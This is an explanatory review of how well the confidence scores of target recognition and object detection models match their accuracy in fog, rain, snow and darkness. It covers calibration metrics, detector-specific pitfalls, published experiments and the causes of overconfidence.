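# Confidence calibration and self-assessed reliability of target recognition models in bad weather and poor light

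## What does a confidence score claim, and how is the claim checked?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, such as tanks in a thermal image or ships in a radar image. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) traces its history to the detection of enemy aircraft on radar in the Second World War. Some ATR acts without a person, as in the last phase of a missile seeker's flight (Ratches, 2011, *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*). In *aided* target recognition, the software marks up the image, and a person decides whether the mark is right and what to do about it.

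The software usually attaches a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to each object it reports. An operator who sees "tank, 0.9" will probably take it to mean that such reports are right about nine times in ten. Only testing can show whether they are, and this matters more when fog, rain or darkness keeps the operator from checking the report by eye. The test methods come almost entirely from general computer vision, where researchers test models on everyday photographs and street scenes. The military literature has its own, older terms for scoring detections. The numbers in this section's examples are invented.

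### From image to score

A classifier assigns a whole image one label from a fixed list, while a detector has to find the objects first. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) describes a detector's output as a set of triples, each with a bounding box, a class label and a score. The number of triples varies from image to image. ATR systems have traditionally split the work in a similar way. In the basic design in the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a front-end stage picks out suspicious regions, and a back-end classifier rejects clutter and labels what is left.

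The score starts as a set of raw numbers, called logits, one for each class. Many networks turn these into scores with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here z_k is the logit for class k. If the logits for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the system reports "tank, 0.84". The scores sum to 1 (apart from rounding) whatever the image contains. Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, applies softmax to each box and includes a "background" class for boxes that contain no object. Other detectors, such as RetinaNet, convert the logit for each class separately, so the scores for one box need not sum to 1.

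Detectors also filter their output before reporting it. They delete the duplicates when they produce several boxes around one object, as they often do, and discard any detection that scores below an operating threshold. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, tested Faster R-CNN on photographs of giraffes and elephants. Its scores for the animals were too low before this filtering and too high after it. Testing the unfiltered output can therefore give the wrong idea of the scores that reach an operator.

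The softmax formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.84 is the probability of being right. *Definitions and Performance Measures* allows that a tank score of 0.8 can count as a probability estimate, but only "with certain restrictions". The scores for all possible outcomes must sum to 1, and a sound statistical interpretation requires training and test data that are random samples from the same population. The chapter notes that people often use "confidence" colloquially for an ATR score, but it prefers to define the word more narrowly as the probability that the actual value of a score is greater than the reported one. Computer vision researchers generally use the word for the score itself.

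Bad weather breaks the requirement about the population because it causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tests detectors trained only on clear daytime driving scenes on scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fog, for example, removes much of the contrast that the network relied on to detect a car. Thermal cameras have a similar problem because, as Ratches points out, the same vehicle can look different by day and by night, from season to season, and after rain.

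### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its predictions scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the score. A model whose scores are higher than the share of its predictions that are right is overconfident. One prediction cannot settle the matter, because it is simply right or wrong. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the smallest useful case: ten predictions at 0.7, of which seven are right, are perfectly calibrated as a group.

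Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so the usual procedure sorts predictions into bands of similar score and compares the average score in each band with the share that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

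B_m is the set of predictions in band m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in the band that were right, and conf is their average score. Suppose a detector reports 200 objects, 100 with scores near 0.9 and 100 with scores near 0.6.

| Average score | Detections | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
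| 0.6 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The ECE of 0.10 is an average over uneven errors. Scores near 0.6 are about right, but those near 0.9, which an operator is most likely to act on, are 18 points too high. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which is 0.18 here.

A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate scores that are too low. The two bands appear at (0.9, 0.72), well below the diagonal, and (0.6, 0.58), just below it. The standard diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a point far below the diagonal may be based on only a few images.

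Images of dense fog or heavy snow are often scarce, and small samples make calibration hard to measure. With 100 detections and 72 right, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.045, so a gap of 0.18 is four standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. The gap of 0.02 in the lower band could easily be due to chance. Lane notes that even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show an error above zero on a finite dataset. The measured error also depends on the choice of bands. If 80 of the detections at 0.9 and 70 of those at 0.6 had been right, two bands would give an ECE of 0.10, but a single wide band would give zero, because the average score and the overall accuracy would both be 0.75.

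The same cancelling can happen between weather conditions, where it is more dangerous. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions that all score 0.8, 900 on clear days and 100 in fog. If 756 of the clear-day predictions and 44 of the fog predictions are right, the total is 800 and the model looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is right only 44% of the time in fog. An ECE computed over mixed weather can therefore be a poor measure of calibration in fog, and the remedy is to compute it separately for each condition. ATR testers already sort test images into bins by operating condition, such as day or night.

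Training does not automatically produce a calibrated network. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer classifier of small, ordinary photographs had an average score well above its accuracy, while a much smaller and older design was close to calibrated. Lane cites later work in which recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks), were among the best calibrated. Overconfidence on familiar images is therefore common but not inevitable. Calibration may differ on unfamiliar images, so it has to be measured in bad weather.

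A second common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a right prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It penalises both miscalibration and confidence scores that fail to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The 200 detections above have a Brier score of 0.239. Changing their confidence scores to 0.72 and 0.58 makes the ECE zero but lowers the Brier score only to 0.223.

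### A calibrated score can still be useless for catching errors

A model that outputs 0.9 for every image and is right 90% of the time is calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its scores don't help an operator decide which tenth of the reports to doubt, because right and wrong predictions get the same score. The model lacks discrimination, the tendency of right predictions to score higher than wrong ones.

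Error-detection AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as one half, as in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), so a model that always outputs 0.9 gets 0.5, the value for a score with no information about correctness. A value of 1 means every right prediction has a higher score than every wrong one.

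The 200 detections contain 130 right and 70 wrong, which makes 9,100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong detection. The right detection has the higher score in 3,024 of them (72 × 42), and the two scores tie in 4,452. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 5,250 / 9,100, or 0.58, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from chance. Changing the two scores to 0.72 and 0.58 does not change the AUROC, because the detections stay in the same order. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) shows the same effect in two simulated models whose scores differ only by a shift, which gives them different ECEs but the same AUROC.

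Scores can also separate right detections from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every right detection scored 0.3 and every wrong one 0.2, the AUROC would be 1, but the scores would be meaningless as probabilities. An operator would do well with such a system only after learning that 0.3 means "certainly right". Aided recognition needs both calibration, so that the operator can take the score at face value, and discrimination, so that the operator knows which detections to check again.

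AUROC can measure two different things in target recognition. ATR engineers have long drawn receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the probability of detecting targets against the probability of false alarms, and the area under such a curve measures how well a system separates targets from clutter. Error-detection AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones, and a mislabelled tank counts as wrong. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) cautions that a higher error-detection AUROC does not by itself make one model a better choice than another, because each model makes different errors. A weak model's many glaring errors may be easier to flag than a strong model's few subtle ones.

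### What is peculiar to detectors

A classifier is right when it names the correct class, but a detector also predicts a box, so someone has to decide how well the box must fit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A common rule accepts a detection of the correct class if its IoU is at least 0.5. Under this rule, small position errors matter more for small objects. If a predicted box 10 pixels square is 3 pixels to one side of the true box, the IoU is 0.54 and the detection passes, but at 4 pixels the IoU drops to 0.43 and it fails. For a box 100 pixels square, a 4-pixel error leaves the IoU at 0.92. Military tests also use other rules, such as a maximum distance between the reported point and the true one. The same detections and scores can be calibrated under one rule and overconfident under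 another.

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, describe the two main ways of adapting ECE. Detection ECE keeps the formula but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported detections that pass the overlap rule. Localisation-aware ECE also multiplies precision by average IoU. If the 72 correct boxes in the top band had an average IoU of 0.8, the confidence of 0.9 would be compared with 0.58, and the gap would grow from 0.18 to 0.32. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, shows that calibration error also depends on whether it is averaged over detections or over images. Averaging over detections gives an image with fifty detections fifty times the weight of an image with one.

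ECE does not account for missed objects, because an object that the detector never reported has no score to compare with an outcome. The 200 detections above have an ECE of 0.10 whether the scenes held 130 real objects or 1,300. The ATR textbook distinguishes detection report reliability, the share of reports that are true targets, from probability of detection, the share of true targets that the system reported. Calibration concerns only the first. A detector that reports the two closest vehicles in fog and misses the other twenty could therefore have a very low ECE.

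The ECE also depends on the operating threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.7 in the worked example would remove all the detections near 0.6 and leave only the badly scored band, so the ECE would rise to 0.18. The 58 correctly found objects among the removed detections would become misses, which the ECE calculation excludes.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call the usual kind of calibration "local" because it covers only the detections a model returns. Their "global" version treats an unreported location as having a score of 0, so a miss counts as an error. One of their measures adds misses to the top score band as if they were false alarms with a score of 1. If 50 objects are missed and the top band is wide enough to include the 0.9 scores, precision in that band drops from 72/100 to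 72/150, and the error averaged over the 200 detections rises from 0.10 to 0.22. A flaw in this measure is that misses can also lower the error. If the top band held 100 detections with an average score of 0.95, all of them correct, five misses would shrink the band's gap between score and precision from 0.05 to almost nothing.

Huseljic and colleagues enter each missed object as a prediction of "background" with probability 1, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. However, *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) warns that computing the Brier score over detections alone leaves out the misses, while computing it over all labels and detections can reward a model for adding spurious low-scoring boxes in empty parts of the image. None of these measures has become standard, and most published calibration figures for detectors do not account for objects the detector missed, so they need to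 be reported with a miss rate.

A miss rate depends on which targets the test counts. ATR test rules may excuse a system for missing targets that are mostly obscured or that a person cannot make out in the image. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms fairly, but in a fog test it could exclude the vehicles that the fog had hidden.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low score can have two different causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant training data. A detector that has seen few night scenes may give a low score to a truck that is plainly visible by moonlight, and training on more night scenes would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, and more training data would not remove it. In thermal imagery, for example, much of a vehicle can be at nearly the same temperature as the ground behind it, so the sensor may record no difference between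 them. Fog usually causes both kinds of uncertainty, since it destroys detail and makes the scene unlike the training images.

An ordinary confidence score is a single number that does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image. More data or retraining may fix the former, while the latter calls for another sensor, a closer look or better weather. Several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty separately, often by comparing the answers of several models, but this estimate is not necessarily a better warning of error. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), which used small everyday photographs, a measure of epistemic uncertainty (called "knowledge uncertainty" in the paper) was much worse at identifying misclassified images than the ordinary confidence score. This is probably partly because many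 of the errors were on ambiguous images of familiar kinds, where lack of training data was not the problem.

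## Does confidence still match accuracy in fog, rain, snow and darkness?

Confidence usually does not match accuracy in these conditions, though the size of the mismatch varies widely between models, and one family of detectors seems at first to be an exception. The measurements in this section come from road scenes and from everyday photographs that researchers degraded by computer. None comes from a military sensor, and few studies have examined the question in infrared imagery.

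### Photographs degraded by computer

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the early experiment that later work usually cites. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), then tested them on corrupted copies of the test images. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities each, using a standard software collection that includes simulated fog, snow and frost as well as noise and blur.

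Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew stronger, whichever method the researchers used. Some methods held up much better than others, as these ECE figures over the damaged versions show:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
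| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, confidence scores and accuracy differed by at least 29 points on average in the worst quarter of the damaged versions. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number chosen on clean images. It worked well on clean and slightly damaged images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose steeply as the damage increased. Dropout averages the predictions from many runs of one network with random parts switched off, and an ensemble averages those of several separately trained networks.

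Ensembles generally did best under heavy corruption, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. On handwritten digits, however, a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights beat the ensembles, but the researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

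These were classifiers from 2019, and each image contained one main subject, so the experiment did not cover detectors or real weather.

### Five detectors trained only on clear days

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* evaluates five detectors trained to find cars, buses, trucks and people. The researchers used clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, with 12,424 for training, 1,757 for validation and 3,563 for testing. They then tested the detectors on real scenes from another collection, ACDC, with 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. Three of the detectors were YOLO models, which predict all their boxes in one pass. The others were the two-stage Faster R-CNN and DETR, which uses a transformer (a network design that relates every part of the image to every other part).

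The accuracy measure was mAP50, mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5. It summarises how precision changes for each class as a detector finds more of the objects, then averages over the classes. The table gives the clear-weather mAP50 and the percentage lost in each condition.

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
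| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. The ECE figures follow a different pattern:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
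| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR became less well calibrated in every kind of bad weather. The three YOLO models had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.022 throughout, and each was slightly better calibrated in bad weather than in clear weather.

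The experiment mixes the effect of weather with the effect of changing datasets, because the researchers did not test on clear-weather ACDC images. For example, all five detectors found buses more accurately in fog than in clear weather, though fog is unlikely to make buses easier to see. The fog set contained only 23 buses, and its scenes may have been easier. The lack of a drop in mAP50 is therefore poor evidence that fog is harmless. Faster R-CNN's calibration also worsened in fog even though its mAP50 held steady. Its ECE rose, and its precision on cars fell from 0.48 to 0.35.

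### Why YOLO's scores look so good

The researchers take the YOLO figures as a sign that these detectors' scores stay reliable in poor visibility, which is surprising because the models lost more than half their mAP50 at night. ECE can be low despite a large loss of accuracy if the scores fall along with the accuracy, and this may be part of what happened. But the way ECE counts boxes could produce the same figures even if the scores that matter were badly wrong.

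A detector can return so many boxes with scores near zero that they dominate the weighted average in the ECE. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran a larger YOLO model on 21,831 BDD100K frames and kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, which gave them 3.34 million boxes, or about 153 per frame. The clear-weather test images in the five-detector experiment contain about 13 labelled objects each, so most of these boxes have to be wrong. Boxes with a score of 0.01 are well calibrated if almost all of them are wrong, and thousands of them can hide a large calibration error at other scores.

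Suppose a detector returns 10,000 boxes at night. Of these, 9,500 score about 0.01, and 1% of them are right. The other 500 score about 0.8, but only half are right. These high-scoring boxes are 30 points overconfident but make up only 5% of the total, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, close to the published YOLO values. Discarding the low-scoring boxes would raise it to 0.30.

This explanation is an inference, because the researchers do not report the score cut-off they used for ECE. If they counted many low-scoring YOLO boxes but few from the other detectors, the cut-off could also explain much of the gap between YOLO and DETR. Recalculating ECE with only the boxes above a realistic operating threshold would settle this.

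Missed objects are probably the other part of the explanation. At night, YOLOv8m's precision on people rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78, while its recall (the share of real objects found) fell from 0.54 to 0.32. It found only 7 of the 57 buses. The published recall figures and object counts imply that, across all four classes, it missed about 28% of objects in clear weather and about 52% at night. These extra misses do not raise the ECE. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore treat recall and calibration as separate requirements for a detector in new surroundings.

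The fall in accuracy also looks worse than it was for most objects, because mAP50 gives the four classes equal weight and cars and people made up 97% of the labelled objects at night. The YOLO models lost 22–28% of their accuracy on cars and 85–91% on trucks, but there were only 22 trucks. ECE doesn't weight the classes equally, so the common ones probably dominate it.

### Were the scores too high or too low?

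ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, but the precision figures help to determine this. A score cannot be less than zero, so scores that are too low can add no more to the ECE than the overall precision.

At night, DETR's precision was 0.18 on cars and 0.35 on people. Pooling all four classes, using the published recall figures and object counts, gives a precision of about 0.19. Its ECE was 0.58. If the pooled precision and the ECE cover the same boxes, at least 0.38 of the 0.58 came from scores that were too high, so DETR was heavily overconfident. By the same calculation, overconfidence accounts for at least 0.06 of Faster R-CNN's ECE of 0.26 at night. In clear weather, its precision on cars was well above its ECE, so the figures are not enough to tell whether its scores were too high or too low. They are even less informative about YOLO, whose errors may be hidden among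 low-scoring boxes.

DETR's results are also weak evidence about the effect of weather, because it performed badly even in good conditions. Its mAP50 in clear weather was 0.28, less than half that of any YOLO model, and its ECE in daylight was already about three quarters of its night-time ECE. All five detectors were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the training data, which may have suited DETR badly. A better-trained DETR might give quite different figures.

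Taylor and colleagues tested YOLO scores in a more practical way, by examining what happens at an operating threshold. They used YOLOv8x with its original training on everyday photographs and set a threshold on clear-day BDD100K images so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. At night, the same threshold missed 28–36%. Setting new thresholds for the night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Even with a cut-off of 0.001, the detector missed 11–18% of the objects.

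Taylor and colleagues also found underconfidence in the same experiment. They trained a second model on BDD100K to turn the detector's output into a probability that each box contained a real object. Its ECE on BDD100K validation images was about 0.1 percentage points. They then applied it to real fog images from DAWN, another collection of traffic scenes. Among boxes given a probability near 9.1%, 17% contained real objects. In fog, a system that discarded boxes just below that level would lose nearly twice as many real objects as its probabilities implied. Bad weather does not always shift confidence in the same direction, and lowering every score in fog would have made this model worse.

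### Vision-language models in low light

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have two confidence signals. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. Internal confidence is the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer:

$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

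Here y_t is the token in position t, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and x is the image and question.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two signals in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which each have about two billion parameters. The models chose from four dish names for each of 100 food photographs, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Ferdous altered the photographs with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution, each at three strengths. The most severe low-light setting cut brightness to 15% of the original and added noise.

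Most types of image degradation did little harm, but severe low light reduced accuracy far more than confidence. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% on clean images to 22%, about chance level. Its stated confidence dropped by only 0.029, to 0.87, and its internal confidence by only 0.057. The ECE reached 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for internal confidence. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its internal confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84. It rarely produced a stated confidence.

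Internal confidence still helped detect errors when images were less severely degraded. In moderate low light, where Qwen2-VL-2B gave 8 wrong answers in 100, the error-detection AUROC was 0.92 for internal confidence and 0.61 for stated confidence. In severe low light, the AUROC for internal confidence fell to 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75), so it may have been no better than chance. Some of the other high values are weak evidence, such as the AUROC of 0.92 on clean images, which is based on a single wrong answer.

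The same model was underconfident on clean images, where it was right 99% of the time but its confidence was typically about 0.9. Ferdous corrected this with temperature scaling, which cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002. Applying the same correction in severe low light raised the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76, because it increased confidence scores that were already far too high.

### A threshold set on clean images

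Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, repeated the food test with three versions of Qwen2-VL: the two-billion-parameter model at its usual 16-bit precision, the same model compressed to 4-bit numbers to save memory, and a compressed model with seven billion parameters. Ferdous also tested what happens when a system answers only if its internal confidence exceeds a threshold. For each of the two compressed models, Ferdous set the threshold so that the model answered 90% of the clean images, then kept the threshold fixed.

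| Model | Images | Share answered | Accuracy when it answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4-bit | Clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

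Six times as many of the smaller model's wrong answers passed the threshold in severe glare as on clean images. Glare was more dangerous than darkness because the model answered more often in glare. In low light, the threshold caught most of the errors; without it, the model would have been wrong on 41% of the images.

In severe low light, the larger model gave no wrong answers above its threshold, but it answered only 39 times. It would have been right on 80% of the images, so the threshold blocked about 41 right answers along with the 20 wrong ones. With only 39 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The result also depended on using the model's internal confidence. Its stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56 at every low-light setting, barely above chance.

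In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B at its usual precision was right on 22% of the images in one experiment and 60% in the other, although the photographs, brightness setting and compression appear to be the same. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because in the later experiment Ferdous gave credit for replies that named the right dish but ignored the requested format. However, this version of the model gave a readable confidence number in about 99% of its replies across all conditions, so badly formatted replies probably don't account for the whole gap. Both experiments still show a large loss of accuracy in severe low light, but the 22% figure needs confirmation.

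The results also differ on whether internal confidence responds to darkness. It hardly changed in the experiment with two small models, but the compressed two-billion-parameter model in the threshold test answered about half as many low-light images as clean ones. The larger model's internal AUROC was 0.89 in severe low light. Larger models may give better warnings, but tests of two model sizes from one family on 100 food photographs are not enough to show this. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the model runs, and the weaker results support that advice.

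### What artificial weather leaves out

Both food experiments used artificial low light, and Ovadia and colleagues used artificial fog and snow. Darkening a daytime photograph and adding noise does not reproduce the headlights, deep shadows and long exposures of a real night photograph. Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used test set of street scenes with computer-generated fog, is similarly limited because its fog is uniform and always in daylight.

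Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather dataset. They measured the correlation between the models' accuracy on artificial corruptions and their accuracy on real ACDC images. A correlation near 1 would mean that models that do well on the artificial corruptions also do well on the real images.

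| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness change | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow was a good guide to real snow, even though the two look quite different to a person. Artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog, and artificial frost was a better one. Brightness changes were the least informative, yet night caused the largest losses in the five-detector experiment. A good average across many corruptions can therefore be weak evidence about the particular conditions an operator faces.

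Agnihotri and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so a model's ECE in artificial fog may predict its ECE in real fog better or worse than these correlations suggest. Testing this would require labelled images of both artificial and real fog, and a stated score cut-off.

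## Why do models stay confident when the image gets worse?

A recognition model learns from its training images how much weight to give each visual cue. In fog the same cue is weaker evidence, but a model trained in clear air still gives it the same weight. Confidence usually falls as the image gets worse, but by less than accuracy does. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) artificially damaged everyday photographs until a classifier had lost about 28 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over four collections, while its mean confidence fell by only 17 points.

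Several causes contribute to this gap. The evidence for them is mathematical or comes from experiments on photographs, handwritten digits and medical scans. None of the experiments used a military sensor.

### No way to answer "cannot tell"

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier give "tank, 0.84", and so do logits of 1, −1 and −2, although every class has less support in the second case. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) illustrates this with a network trained on handwritten digits. On a scatter plot, the highest and lowest logits separated digits fairly well from noise and unrelated photographs, but that separation disappeared after softmax.

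A classifier's scores must sum to 1 across the classes it was trained on, even if the image shows none of them. Equal scores would be the closest it could come to indicating that the image is unreadable, but ordinary training includes no unreadable images that would teach it to give them. When Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of letters to classifiers trained only on digits, most of the methods they tested gave high-confidence answers.

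The "background" class in some detectors does not solve this problem, because it means that no object is present, not that the image is too poor to judge. If a detector labels a fog-covered truck as background, the truck is missing from the output. Detectors that score each class separately can give every class a low score, but low scores also do not distinguish an empty road from a hidden one.

### Training enlarges the scores

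Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

where p_y is the score of the correct class. For a tank image with logits 4, 2 and 1, the score is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the answer unchanged but raises the score to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove that this holds generally: once the network classifies a training image correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by enlarging the logits.

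This does limited harm on clear images, because the network is usually right about them, but the enlarged scale also applies to images it often gets wrong. Wei and colleagues trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and found that its logits also grew during training for pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. When they trained a network with the overall size of the logits held constant, its accuracy was about the same, but its confidence on most of the house numbers dropped to around 0.1, the lowest possible with ten classes. This is good evidence that logit size causes overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects, though the experiment did not include familiar subjects in bad weather.

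*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports a related effect on ordinary test images. While a network was training on CIFAR-10, its ECE on the test set began to rise after 150 passes through the data. The paper links this to cross-entropy's tendency to enlarge the network's weights.

### High confidence far from the training data

Many image networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input to such a network, multiplying every value in the input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

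The proof rests on the shape of the function that the network computes. ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α eventually takes it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top logit and any other has the form

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

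where v and a are constants for that region. The first term grows with α and the second does not, so the gap increases without limit and softmax approaches 1. The theorem needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical v in any region.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because real images have a maximum brightness. Their experiments are more relevant. They measured confidence on smoothed noise images within the normal brightness range, and separately measured how far they had to scale up random pixels to reach 99.9% confidence.

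| Training images | Mean confidence, own test images | Mean confidence, noise images | Median scaling for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.9 |

Even with the scaled-up pixels forced back into the normal range, more than 98% of the images in each case received a confidence above 95%. A camera might produce similar images if it amplified pure noise until many pixels were fully black or white.

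Hein and colleagues eliminated this overconfidence on noise images by training the CIFAR-10 network to score all classes equally on noise and slightly altered versions of it. The network's mean confidence on noise fell to 0.10, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other subjects, stayed at 0.76. Training on one kind of unfamiliar image did not reduce confidence on another, so a network trained this way on noise might still be overconfident in fog.

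Fog and darkness also reduce contrast or brightness, whereas the theorem concerns images with larger and larger values. In *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) report that multiplying one photograph's pixel values by 0.7 lowered the top score from 0.92 to 0.88, and multiplying them by 1.3 raised it to 0.97. They argue that a brighter input produces larger values in every layer and therefore larger logits. Their argument is exact only for a network without added constants, and one photograph is little evidence, but the result suggests that darkening alone should reduce confidence. Overconfidence may be a greater danger when a camera or its software brightens the image again.

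### Damage that resembles the wrong class

A network combines thousands of features, and image degradation can alter them in ways that match the wrong class quite well. A badly degraded image of a tank can therefore get a high score for "truck", rather than the similar scores for "tank" and "truck" that one might expect.

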